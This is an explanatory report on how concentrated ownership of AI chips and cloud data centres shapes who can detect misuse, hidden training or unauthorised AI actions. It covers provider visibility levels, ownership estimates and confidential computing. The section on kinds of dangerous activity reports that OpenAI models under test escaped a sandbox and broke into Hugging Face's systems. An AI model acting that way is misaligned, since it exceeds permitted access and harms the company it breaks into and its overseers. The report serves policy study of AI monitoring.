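# How concentrated access to cloud infrastructure changes who can notice dangerous AI activity

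## How large AI systems run in rented data centres

Cloud infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the data centres, specialised chips and networks that companies use to build AI models and run them for customers. A compute provider is a company that supplies this computing power, whether to outside customers or to its own AI teams. The largest providers are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), and a handful of companies own most of the world's AI computing power. If somebody uses an AI system to prepare an attack, or trains a dangerous model in secret, many of the first traces appear on these companies' machines. Who can notice such activity depends a good deal on who owns the machines, who rents them, and what each side can see of the other.

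### Training, inference and the hardware

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To set the weights during training, the developer's software feeds the model text or other data, measures the error in its predictions, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, with the weights fixed.

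Both kinds of work run on accelerators, chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Several accelerators sit in one computer, called a server or node. Linked nodes form a cluster, and a data centre houses clusters and supplies them with power and cooling. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of compute providers as go-betweens for AI companies and regulators, uses "workload" for any computing task on such hardware. Training a model is one workload, and answering users' requests with it is another.

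Training a model and running it (inference) look very different to a cloud provider. A large training run is a single job on tens of thousands of accelerators, which developers have generally kept close together because they exchange results constantly and need fast links. Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). But a popular model runs in a great many copies, and the same paper concluded that most AI computing already went to inference. A large training run is therefore physically hard to overlook, while a harmful request is one among millions. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers misuse that needs unusually heavy inference, and finds it uncertain whether a cloud provider would notice even that.

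### A training run in Texas

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gives an idea of how many parties one run involves. Axios reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at a Texas site of Stargate, its data-centre building programme (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Axios does not name the town, but Abilene seems most likely because OpenAI trained an earlier model, GPT-5.5, there (OpenAI, *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, 2026), and the site is due to host the company's largest cluster.

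The chips at Abilene come from Nvidia. A chip maker knows roughly how much hardware its large customers have, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Astra was trained on about 100,000 GPUs (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*). Selling a chip does not ordinarily let the seller see what the buyer runs on it.

A second group of companies provides the land and buildings. Lancium owns the land, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. Crusoe (2025), which is developing the campus, announced that it was funding the eight buildings through a joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised Blue Owl, says in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development*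 (2025) that the whole campus is on long-term lease to a single "Fortune 100 hyperscaler tenant". However, McNevin names both Oracle and OpenAI as lessees in *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. Most likely, Oracle holds the lease and OpenAI uses the site through Oracle.

That reading fits Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in a directory that the research group compiles from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips, but not as the operator of the facility, and OpenAI as the chips' user. Oracle is the cloud operator, which means it provides the computing service that runs on the hardware. As the AI developer, OpenAI has its own staff write the training code, choose the data and keep the resulting weights. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the site at 824 megawatts of computing equipment, with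 a capacity equal to about a million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Crusoe designed each building to run up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips on one network, so a run of Astra's size would fill about two of the site's eight buildings.

Most of these parties know a lot about the site but almost nothing about the workload. About 3,000 people worked on the construction site each day in May 2025. A landlord or lender can learn how much electricity the buildings draw, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. OpenAI has first-hand evidence of the training itself, and Oracle has a less detailed form of it.

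### Renting machines and calling a hosted model

How much of its own software a provider runs on a machine depends on what the customer rents. A tenant, meaning a customer that runs its own software on a provider's machines, has two main options. It can rent virtual machines, where the provider's software divides a physical computer into isolated parts and keeps running underneath them. Or it can rent "bare metal", a whole physical computer with none of the provider's software on it. Oracle advertises that it installs no software on its bare-metal machines and that the customer controls everything from the operating system up. Its bare-metal range includes GB200 systems, the type on which OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, and Oracle's *GPU Instances* lists clusters of up to 131,072 GPUs.

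When Oracle rents out a bare-metal server, it cannot see the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues note that the provider still controls its network, and it has to know which customers hold which servers to bill them.

A customer can also use a hosted model, which another company runs, without handling any machines. The customer sends requests over the internet and pays by use. The host's software has to process the text of each request to produce an answer. The host chooses, when designing the service, whether any employee can read that text and whether to keep a copy.

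Suppose an insurer (the business customer) builds an assistant for its claims department using GPT-6 Astra. It buys access to the model through Amazon Bedrock, the hosted-model service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Amazon made Astra generally available there on 8 September (Amazon, 2026). When a claims handler (the end user) types a question, the insurer's application adds instructions and perhaps a policy document, then sends everything to Bedrock. AWS checks the insurer's credentials, runs the model on infrastructure it manages, returns the answer and charges the insurer's account.

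The claims handler has seen one exchange, but the insurer can choose to record every exchange its application makes. OpenAI's developer documentation for Bedrock states that AWS does not share the content of exchanges with OpenAI under either the default setting or zero data retention, so OpenAI, which trained the model, normally receives neither the question nor the answer. AWS staff ordinarily have no technical means of reading the exchange either. Under zero data retention, AWS does not write it to lasting storage. Under the default setting, AWS keeps traffic from certain OpenAI models for up to 30 days if automated classifiers have flagged it, so that it can be used in automated abuse detection.

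Customers can also reach Astra through Microsoft's cloud or directly from OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that for Astra-class models, OpenAI runs classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and halt it automatically. So a model trained in Oracle's cloud answers requests in Amazon's and Microsoft's, and the company that knows the model best may never hold those requests. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the firms which allocate training clusters also serve inference requests, and could in principle keep similar records of both. It adds that privacy is a bigger problem for inference, because inspecting individual queries affects users directly, while inspecting a training run does not.

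### The four steps of noticing

Dangerous activity leads to a response only if someone completes four steps:

1. An observer has access to a trace of the activity, such as a log, a request, a bill or a power reading.
2. The observer recognises the trace as a sign of danger.
3. The observer is free to report it.
4. The report reaches someone who can act.

In a hypothetical case, a criminal group rents bare-metal machines through a front company and runs a freely downloadable model on them to write attack code aimed at hospitals. The nearest outsider is a technician at the compute provider. The attack goes ahead in each of four versions of this case. In the first, she can see only that the machines are busy and the customer has paid, so she has no sign of the misuse. In the second, the customer reports a fault and carelessly attaches a file with some of the model's output, but she takes it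 for ordinary security testing. In the third, she understands what the output is, but the contract bars the provider from disclosing a customer's material without that customer's consent, and her manager holds her to it. In the fourth, the contract allows disclosure, but she writes to the general inbox of a government office that has no authority over cloud companies, and nobody forwards the message.

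The technician becomes a direct observer once she has the file, or even the usage records, because these are first-hand traces of the workload. An automated monitoring system can also be a direct observer. An independent witness is a direct observer who can report without the permission of the party whose activity is in question. Whether an observer is independent depends more on the situation than on the person. With a suitable contract, the technician could be an independent witness to a tenant's crime. If her own employer were secretly training a model, she would need legal protection or a willingness to lose her job.

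### Four kinds of dangerous activity

The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including possible loss of control) and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. Unlike systemic risks, the following dangers can show up as suspicious workloads, and different people are able to see the evidence of each.

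- Misuse is the use of an AI system by a customer or end user to cause harm, for instance to carry out a cyberattack. The host of the model may hold the evidence, or the tenant alone if it runs its own copy.
- Insider abuse is the harmful use of legitimate access by someone inside a developer, a provider or a customer, such as an engineer who copies a model's weights to sell them. Colleagues and access logs are the likeliest sources of evidence.
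- Hidden training means training a model while concealing it from a provider, a regulator or the public that is entitled to know. A cloud operator may be able to catch a tenant at it. When the operator is itself the one training, that check disappears.
- Unauthorised action by an AI system needs no malicious human. The system does something that nobody with authority over it permitted. In July 2026 came the disclosure that OpenAI models under test had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios mentions the incident as one reason why worries about the pace of AI development have grown.

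### Two opposed arguments

One line of thought holds that concentrated ownership removes independent witnesses. Its premises are roughly these:

1. People outside can often find a large data centre, but finding it does not identify the models inside. Sastry and colleagues say that this would require the owners to monitor and report how customers use their computers.
2. If few companies own the machines, few people outside those companies hold first-hand traces of a large workload.
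3. Some developers run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues warn that developer and provider are then essentially the same entity and may have an incentive to collude, which weakens the check that a separate provider would supply.
4. Regulators are left to rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues doubt that such reports are always reliable.

It would follow that the more concentrated the ownership, the lower the chance that someone able to speak sees the danger.

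The contrary argument treats concentration as an advantage, because it creates a few well-equipped points from which to watch everything:

1. Large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which Sastry and colleagues describe as detectable and countable in a way that data and algorithms are not.
2. One provider can follow a training run across its own data centres fairly easily, according to Heim and colleagues, but a run that a customer splits among several providers is much harder to piece together. Fewer providers leave fewer gaps.
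3. Providers' existing records already cover the core indicators that monitoring would need, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.
4. A provider that finds a violation can cut off the customer's access itself.

On this view concentration raises the chance that somebody notices, and shortens the path from noticing to acting.

These premises appear separately in published work, where they serve other purposes. Heim and colleagues, whose work supplies premises for both sides, argue for giving compute providers regulatory duties. Sastry and colleagues assess computing power as a policy tool. Both conclusions about how likely anyone is to notice dangerous activity are inferences drawn by combining these premises.

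The arguments for and against concentration also concern different steps. The argument for it is mostly about access and recognition, plus the power to act once a provider is convinced, while the argument against it is mostly about freedom to report, especially when the provider is the suspect. Both could therefore be right about the steps they address, and the net effect would then depend on which step fails most often.

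Each side's argument also rests on assumptions that may not hold. The argument from lost witnesses assumes that more owners would mean more people who can see something, but a hundred small firms renting out bare machines might see very little between them. The argument for a few strong watchpoints assumes that providers can recognise dangerous work when customers try to hide it, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has systematically tested how well providers can classify workloads under deliberate evasion. It also assumes that the dangerous work passes through the watchpoints. Alexander, whose argument *Beyond Training* summarises, thinks highly capable open-weight models have made this kind of control partly obsolete, because anyone can download the weights and people can run the models without going through a few large clouds.

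## How few companies hold AI computing power

Both arguments assume that a handful of companies hold most of the hardware, but "hold" can mean own, operate or use. The owner bought the chip, the operator runs the machine it sits in and keeps the bills and usage records, and the user decides what it computes. At Abilene, Oracle is the owner and operator, and OpenAI is the user. Google is all three when it trains its Gemini models in its own data centres.

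The operator of the chips matters most for noticing dangerous activity, because an owner can have little contact with them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips, leases them to the AI developer Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt. Its lenders probably cannot see what runs on the chips. The best public estimates, from Epoch AI, count chips by owner, but they assign rented chips to the cloud company that supplies them and ignore strict legal title where investors share ownership. The "owner" in these estimates is therefore usually the operator as well.

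### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owned about a quarter, equal to roughly 5 million H100s, mostly in TPUs, its own accelerators. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

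Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from the sellers' accounts. Its *Methodology* explains that it first estimates how many chips each maker sold, using revenue and average prices. It converts the total into H100 equivalents based on how many 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second, so one seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. It then assigns TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each customer's capital spending. For 2025, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from about 11% to 13%, because the lower figure implied that Meta had spent a shrinking part of its budget on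 Nvidia chips during an AI building boom.

The result is rough because it counts chips when the maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. It also leaves out chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, as well as foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), an error in subtracting Oracle's chips made the world total about 5% too high until April 2026, and the researchers added estimates of chips smuggled into China only at the end of that month. An earlier Epoch AI count put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. The rise since early 2024 is probably real, but its size could easily be off by a few percentage points.

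The location of the chips affects which government could demand access to them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI had published no ownership shares for later quarters. This gap is serious because AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3 times a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, the chips in the 2025 count make up only about a third of those that exist now. The five companies' share would have fallen below 60% only if they had bought less than about 55% of the chips added since. This is possible, because in the quarter to January 2026 Nvidia's five largest customers accounted for only a little over half of its data-centre revenue, and sales to its other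 customers grew faster.

But Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, doubled its TPU shipments in one quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is two-fifths of the AI computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. If most of these chips go to Google's own data centres, the five companies' share has probably stayed above 60%. Some will go elsewhere, since OpenAI now plans to buy TPUs (Parekh 2026, *AI: Google's TPU Moment*).

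### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated the computing power available to five leading developers. The OpenAI estimate is the firmest, because the company disclosed that its rented data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The Anthropic estimate relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. For the laboratories inside Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess what share of the parent company's chips each one gets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names most of the developers' suppliers.

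| Developer | Computing power used, end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents (90% range) | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Mainly Amazon and Google; SpaceX and CoreWeave joined in 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta, with newer rentals from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius |
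| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million. Sellers had delivered around 20 million by then, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of working capacity, and Epoch AI judged the share to be "probably" under half. The rest probably went to smaller model makers, people running open-weight models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements, among other things. An inspector who watched only the five developers would miss about half of the world's AI computing, including much of what a criminal might rent.

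Much of these companies' computing also goes to research and training, which customers don't see, whereas each user of a public model sees at least one exchange. About half of OpenAI's 2025 computing went to research and training, and Anthropic's share is larger. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Only the staff and systems of Anthropic and its compute providers could directly observe the rest.

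Use of computing power is also becoming more concentrated. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at 3x. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a deliberately simplified example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to control most usable capacity by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *By 2028, most of the world's AI computing power will belong to just two companies*. Epoch AI is more cautious about whether chip production could keep up.

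### Whether new companies add new observers

Several trends bring more companies into the business, though some of the newcomers can see very little.

Specialised AI clouds, often called neoclouds, mainly rent out accelerators. CoreWeave and Nebius are two of the best known. When OpenAI rents directly from CoreWeave, CoreWeave becomes another direct observer, with its own staff and records. But CoreWeave also rents to Microsoft, which passes some neocloud capacity on to its customers. In that arrangement, CoreWeave has the machines while Microsoft knows who the customer is, and neither necessarily has enough information to recognise a problem. Neoclouds are also not very independent of the largest companies. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers supplied 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's revenue, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI.

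Spreading work over more providers can also leave each with a smaller share of it. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company's hardware from several partners as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic can move work within that pool, and no supplier can follow it from one cloud to the next. Amazon is the supplier best placed to observe Anthropic's work, at an Indiana campus with about 700,000 Trainium chips where Anthropic is the only user or by far the largest.

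Some developers want to own their hardware. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of the chips it used. OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken an interest in doing the same. If they did, Epoch AI's ownership figures would show computing power spread across more companies, with a smaller share held by the hyperscalers. But there would be fewer outside witnesses, because when a developer moves a training run from Amazon's cloud into its own building, no outside company has first-hand traces of it anymore.

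The strongest case that concentration helps outsiders notice dangerous AI activity comes from AI companies that rent computing power from their rivals. Meta used to train its models on its own machines, with no outside operator, but has now signed contracts with Google and Oracle. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. If SpaceX still runs the Memphis site, its engineers can see the bills and power records for Anthropic's work there, and they have the technical knowledge to interpret them. However, the rent also gives SpaceX a strong reason not to upset Anthropic.

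### Providers as parents and shareholders

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mostly use machines owned by their parent companies. On Epoch AI's middle estimates, these three accounted for about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025. So roughly half of the five developers' computing involved hardly any outside operator, regardless of how many cloud companies were in the market.

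The other half belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power. Their providers are separate companies but have invested in them. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI, though later funding rounds may have diluted that stake. Anthropic's ties are easier to trace because it went public in November 2026. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives Amazon 14.7% and Google 13.7%, and notes that Amazon could reach 23.8% by converting the rest of its loans into shares. Microsoft and Nvidia were among the suppliers that agreed to buy more stock at the offering.

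Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). All three companies sell access to Anthropic's models and also compete with it using their own models.

These shares generally carry no votes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that a company called Founder LLC was due to hold 50.1% of the voting power. Amazon and Google's investment therefore gives them no say over Anthropic's conduct, while a scandal at Anthropic would harm them as shareholders, suppliers and resellers. How far these interests discourage reporting depends partly on what contracts and the law require of Amazon and Google. Amazon could still be an independent witness to what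 Anthropic does, in the strict sense that it does not need Anthropic's permission to exist or trade, but it is much less disinterested than a university computing centre would be.

### Whether there were witnesses to lose

Universities and governments once owned a far larger share of the hardware. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The 2019 figure may understate companies' share, because the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and public computing centres tend to publish their specifications while companies often don't.

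Public bodies owned machines, but this did not put them close to the most advanced training. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, on a cluster that Microsoft provided (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Earlier, in 2012, university researchers led the field and ownership of AI hardware was about as dispersed as it could be. A team in Toronto trained the image-recognition system AlexNet on two gaming cards that year, and probably nobody outside the team was in a position to watch.

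The clearest exception is BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers trained in 2022 on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. The group posted its training logs online so anyone could follow the run, and the centre's staff had direct access to the machines. But the group chose to be open, and BLOOM was about the size of GPT-3, which was already two years old. There is no well-known case of outsiders observing a leading company's most advanced training run without that company's consent.

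Concentration has reduced the number of potential witnesses to dangerous AI activity more than the number of actual ones. In 2019, a public computing centre could plausibly have hosted a training run near the frontier, and its engineers would have learned first-hand what such a run looks like. Today, very few people outside the large companies and their suppliers have worked on a training run as large as GPT-6 Astra's.

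## What a cloud provider can and cannot see

A cloud provider may not see what its own machines compute, as with Oracle's bare-metal servers, but it always knows something about the customer's work. Heim and colleagues sort what a provider might know into five levels, based on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers.

### Five levels of information

| Level | Examples | Do providers normally collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
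|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
| Node measurements | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
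| Code and data | Training program, data set, settings | No | Unclear; it depends on how the provider checks |

Identity records connect a workload to a person or company, which matters most after an incident, when investigators need to know who rented the machines. They are also the easiest records to fake. For instance, a customer can rent through a front company. Banks investigate who ultimately owns a risky customer, and Heim and colleagues think compute providers could do the same for the few customers who rent enough hardware to train a leading model. A criminal who rents a few servers would probably never be investigated that closely.

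A customer that gives a false name still cannot easily hide how many chips it rented, because the provider creates the billing record. The number of chips, their speed and the hours of use set an upper limit on how much computation the customer could have done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recounts that a 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, made 10²⁶ operations a reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of that size takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, so a customer with a tenth as many chips over the same period could not have done one on that provider's machines. But the billing record does not show whether the customer trained one large model or a hundred small ones, or whether it rented more chips elsewhere. Heim and colleagues also found that no major provider published exactly how it measures and invoices usage.

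Providers monitor power and network traffic to keep their clusters healthy, and these measurements also give clues about what customers are running. Servers that constantly exchange data are probably working on one job. A large training run tends to keep its chips steadily busy and exchange little data with the internet, whereas a public-facing model's chip use rises and falls with demand. A customer can disguise these patterns, for example by choosing an inefficient algorithm, but it then pays for computing power that it partly wastes.

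Measurements inside each server can reveal more. Accelerators have built-in counters that record details such as the precision of the arithmetic. Heavy use of low-precision arithmetic suggests AI rather than scientific simulation. However, the provider usually needs its own software on the server to read the counters, and on a bare-metal machine it has none. Heim and colleagues add that it would be unusual for a provider to collect this much detail about a single customer.

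Only the customer's code and data show what a model is for. Under their terms, providers generally cannot look at either without permission, unless the law requires it or they need to do so to keep the cluster running.

### Keeping the provider's staff out

Without special protection, the company that runs a server could read much of the data on it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a security study of Nvidia's hardware, explains that when an Nvidia GPU is in its ordinary mode, the host machine's administrators can freely read and change the chip's memory, which may hold a customer's data. Cloud companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent this, since some of their largest customers are also their competitors.

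Encryption protects data in storage and as it crosses a network, but ordinarily not while it is in use, because a server has to decrypt the data to compute with it, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Cloud companies also isolate customers from one another with a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into virtual machines and stops one customer's machine from reading another's memory. This isolation does not by itself keep out the provider, which controls the hypervisor.

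Amazon Web Services (AWS) built the Nitro System, the hardware and software under its modern rented servers, to keep out its own employees. AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's machine. Even the most privileged employees can use only a fixed set of administrative commands, which AWS logs and audits. None of these commands gives access to customer data. AWS (2026) makes the same promise for machines with AI accelerators and has written the restrictions into its service terms. According to AWS, the security consultancy NCC Group has independently validated the approach.

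AWS acknowledges that the design prevents its engineers from investigating certain rare faults on the machine where they occur, so they have to reproduce them with the customer on separate hardware. This also removes one way a provider might discover misuse by accident, because an engineer investigating a strange crash no longer comes across the customer's files.

### Confidential computing

Amazon still writes and updates the Nitro software, so its customers have to trust Amazon. Confidential computing moves most of that trust to the companies that make the chips. Gu and colleagues describe how it works on an H100:

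1. The server's main processor keeps the customer's virtual machine in encrypted memory, under a key that the provider's software never holds.
2. The GPU starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The GPU and the virtual machine then agree on a set of secret keys.
3. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, using a key that derives from a secret fixed in the chip during manufacture. The customer's software compares the report with Nvidia's reference values. This check, known as attestation, shows that the chip is genuine and in the expected state.
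4. Data crosses between the processor and the GPU in encrypted form. The GPU decrypts it only inside a protected region of its own memory, which the host cannot read.

To test the barrier, Gu and colleagues tried to read every control register on an H100 from the host, as a hostile administrator might. In ordinary mode, about 8% of the reads returned a value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero and most of the rest returned error codes. Only 1,042 of about four million locations still returned a value, and Nvidia has not published what those locations do. The researchers also found that the host could follow the status of some commands and might be able to guess the size of large data transfers from their timing, but these leaks fall far short of revealing what a model is learning.

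Confidential mode also removes some node measurements. On an H100, it disables all performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. The provider can still see the customer's identity, the bill and most cluster measurements. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the host still starts the virtual machines and assigns GPUs to them, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of the mode's performance. A provider can therefore still count the chips and meter the power.

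The mode used to be too slow or too limited for much AI work, but this is changing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Protection slowed models answering requests by about 1–3% when the software was well configured and by 30–40% when it was poorly configured. It usually slowed training by 10–13%, because the GPUs had to encrypt everything they sent one another. It did not increase power use.

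Training across many servers is harder. On these chips, confidential mode blocks GPUs in different servers from exchanging data directly, so the data has to go through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting delay, but a run like GPT-6 Astra's depends heavily on direct connections between GPUs in different servers. In 2026, confidential computing is practical for serving models and for small training runs, but probably not yet for the largest runs.

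Google's cloud offers the mode on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Nvidia's latest platform, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack of GPUs. Nvidia (2026) names Microsoft, CoreWeave, Nebius and SpaceXAI among the clouds adopting its confidential computing. Amazon, Google and Oracle are not on that list, though Google's H100 service shows the list is incomplete. There seem to be no public figures for how much AI work runs in confidential mode.

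The protection has a physical weakness. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which use a small device fitted between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way current processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, which gives an attacker a pattern to exploit, and only new hardware can fix this. Physical security keeps most outsiders from fitting such a device, but the provider's own technicians already have access to the servers. Schneier points out that people with physical access are exactly the threat the technology is supposed to stop. A determined provider might therefore be able to read a customer's data, but only by fitting these devices to its own servers, which makes the method unsuitable for routine monitoring.

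Confidential computing limits what a provider can see, but it also protects customers against theft and tampering by the provider's staff, other tenants and hackers who take over the host. A technician who can read a server's memory might notice that a tenant is training something dangerous, but could also copy a developer's weights and sell them. Confidential computing largely prevents both. Anthropic, which rents from its competitors, benefits from this trade-off. The effect on everyone else is harder to judge, because preventing theft can also prevent misuse of stolen weights, and the provider's staff rarely looked at customers' code and data even when they could.

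The same hardware might eventually restore some of the lost visibility. A customer could use attestation to prove to a provider or regulator that it had run a particular safety test, or had left out a particular data set, without revealing anything else. *PAL*M* (2026) develops proofs of this kind for large models. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use. The methods also depend on cooperation, since a customer hiding a training run will not volunteer a proof, but a provider could require one before renting out large clusters.

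### One cluster, three models

Suppose a small biotechnology company rents 512 H100s for 30 days and tells the provider it is training a model to find new drugs. This may be true, but the company could instead be training a general-purpose language model or a model meant to help make a virus more dangerous. Assume all three models would be about the same size. They could also have similar designs, because many protein models share their basic architecture with language models.

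The company's name, papers and bill are the same in each case. The rental provides roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about 1/350 of the computing in Heim and colleagues' estimate for a 10²⁶-operation run. OpenAI used about that much to train GPT-3. The provider can therefore rule out a model on the scale of today's leading systems, but not a smaller general model.

Power and network readings would show 64 servers working steadily on one job, which matches what the company said it would be doing. If the company had instead claimed to be simulating the movement of molecules, traffic between the servers might reveal that the claim was false, though power readings alone would not.

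The provider has a modest chance of detecting the general model. It measures how much data customers copy in, and text for a language model may take up more space than the data the company declared. Counters inside the servers might suggest an unexpected model design. If the company later opened the model to the public from the same cluster, requests would arrive from all over the internet. Any of these signs could justify questioning the customer, but none would be proof, and a careful customer could avoid most of them.

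Telling the harmful biology model from the drug model is much harder. Both could use the same code and chips for the same length of time and differ only in their training data. The 2023 US order had a special reporting rule for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and colleagues note that it specified no way to verify what developers reported. To check, a provider would need access to the data itself. Even then, the employee reading it would have to know some virology, since a company designing vaccines might use many of the same sequences.

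### Who inside a provider can look

No large provider appears to publish which jobs give access to each level of information, or how many people hold those jobs. Heim and colleagues list the reasons providers give for collecting each kind of record, and we can make a rough estimate from those reasons and AWS's security documents.

| Level | Roles that probably have access |
|---|---|
| Customer identity | Sales and account managers, billing staff, fraud and compliance teams |
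| Billing records | Billing and finance staff, account managers, capacity planners |
| Cluster measurements | Network and reliability engineers; facilities staff for power |
| Node measurements | Hardware and performance engineers, if the provider has software on the server |
| Code and data | Ordinarily nobody; support engineers if the customer sends them files; a few legal and technical staff under a legal order, if the data is readable |

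More people probably see identity records than any other data about a customer, and some of them work outside the provider. Heim and colleagues report that providers share customer records with other companies to prevent fraud and with outside vendors for marketing. But a fraud analyst who doubts that a biotechnology company is real may never see its network traffic, and the engineer who watches the traffic may have no reason to look up the customer. Neither would have much to report until someone combined what they knew.

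Data-centre technicians can touch the machines but normally cannot read anything on them. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* states that the company strictly controls entry at the perimeter and at each building, but does not give the number of people admitted. AWS's auditors can use logs of administrative commands to see what employees did, but not what the customer was computing.

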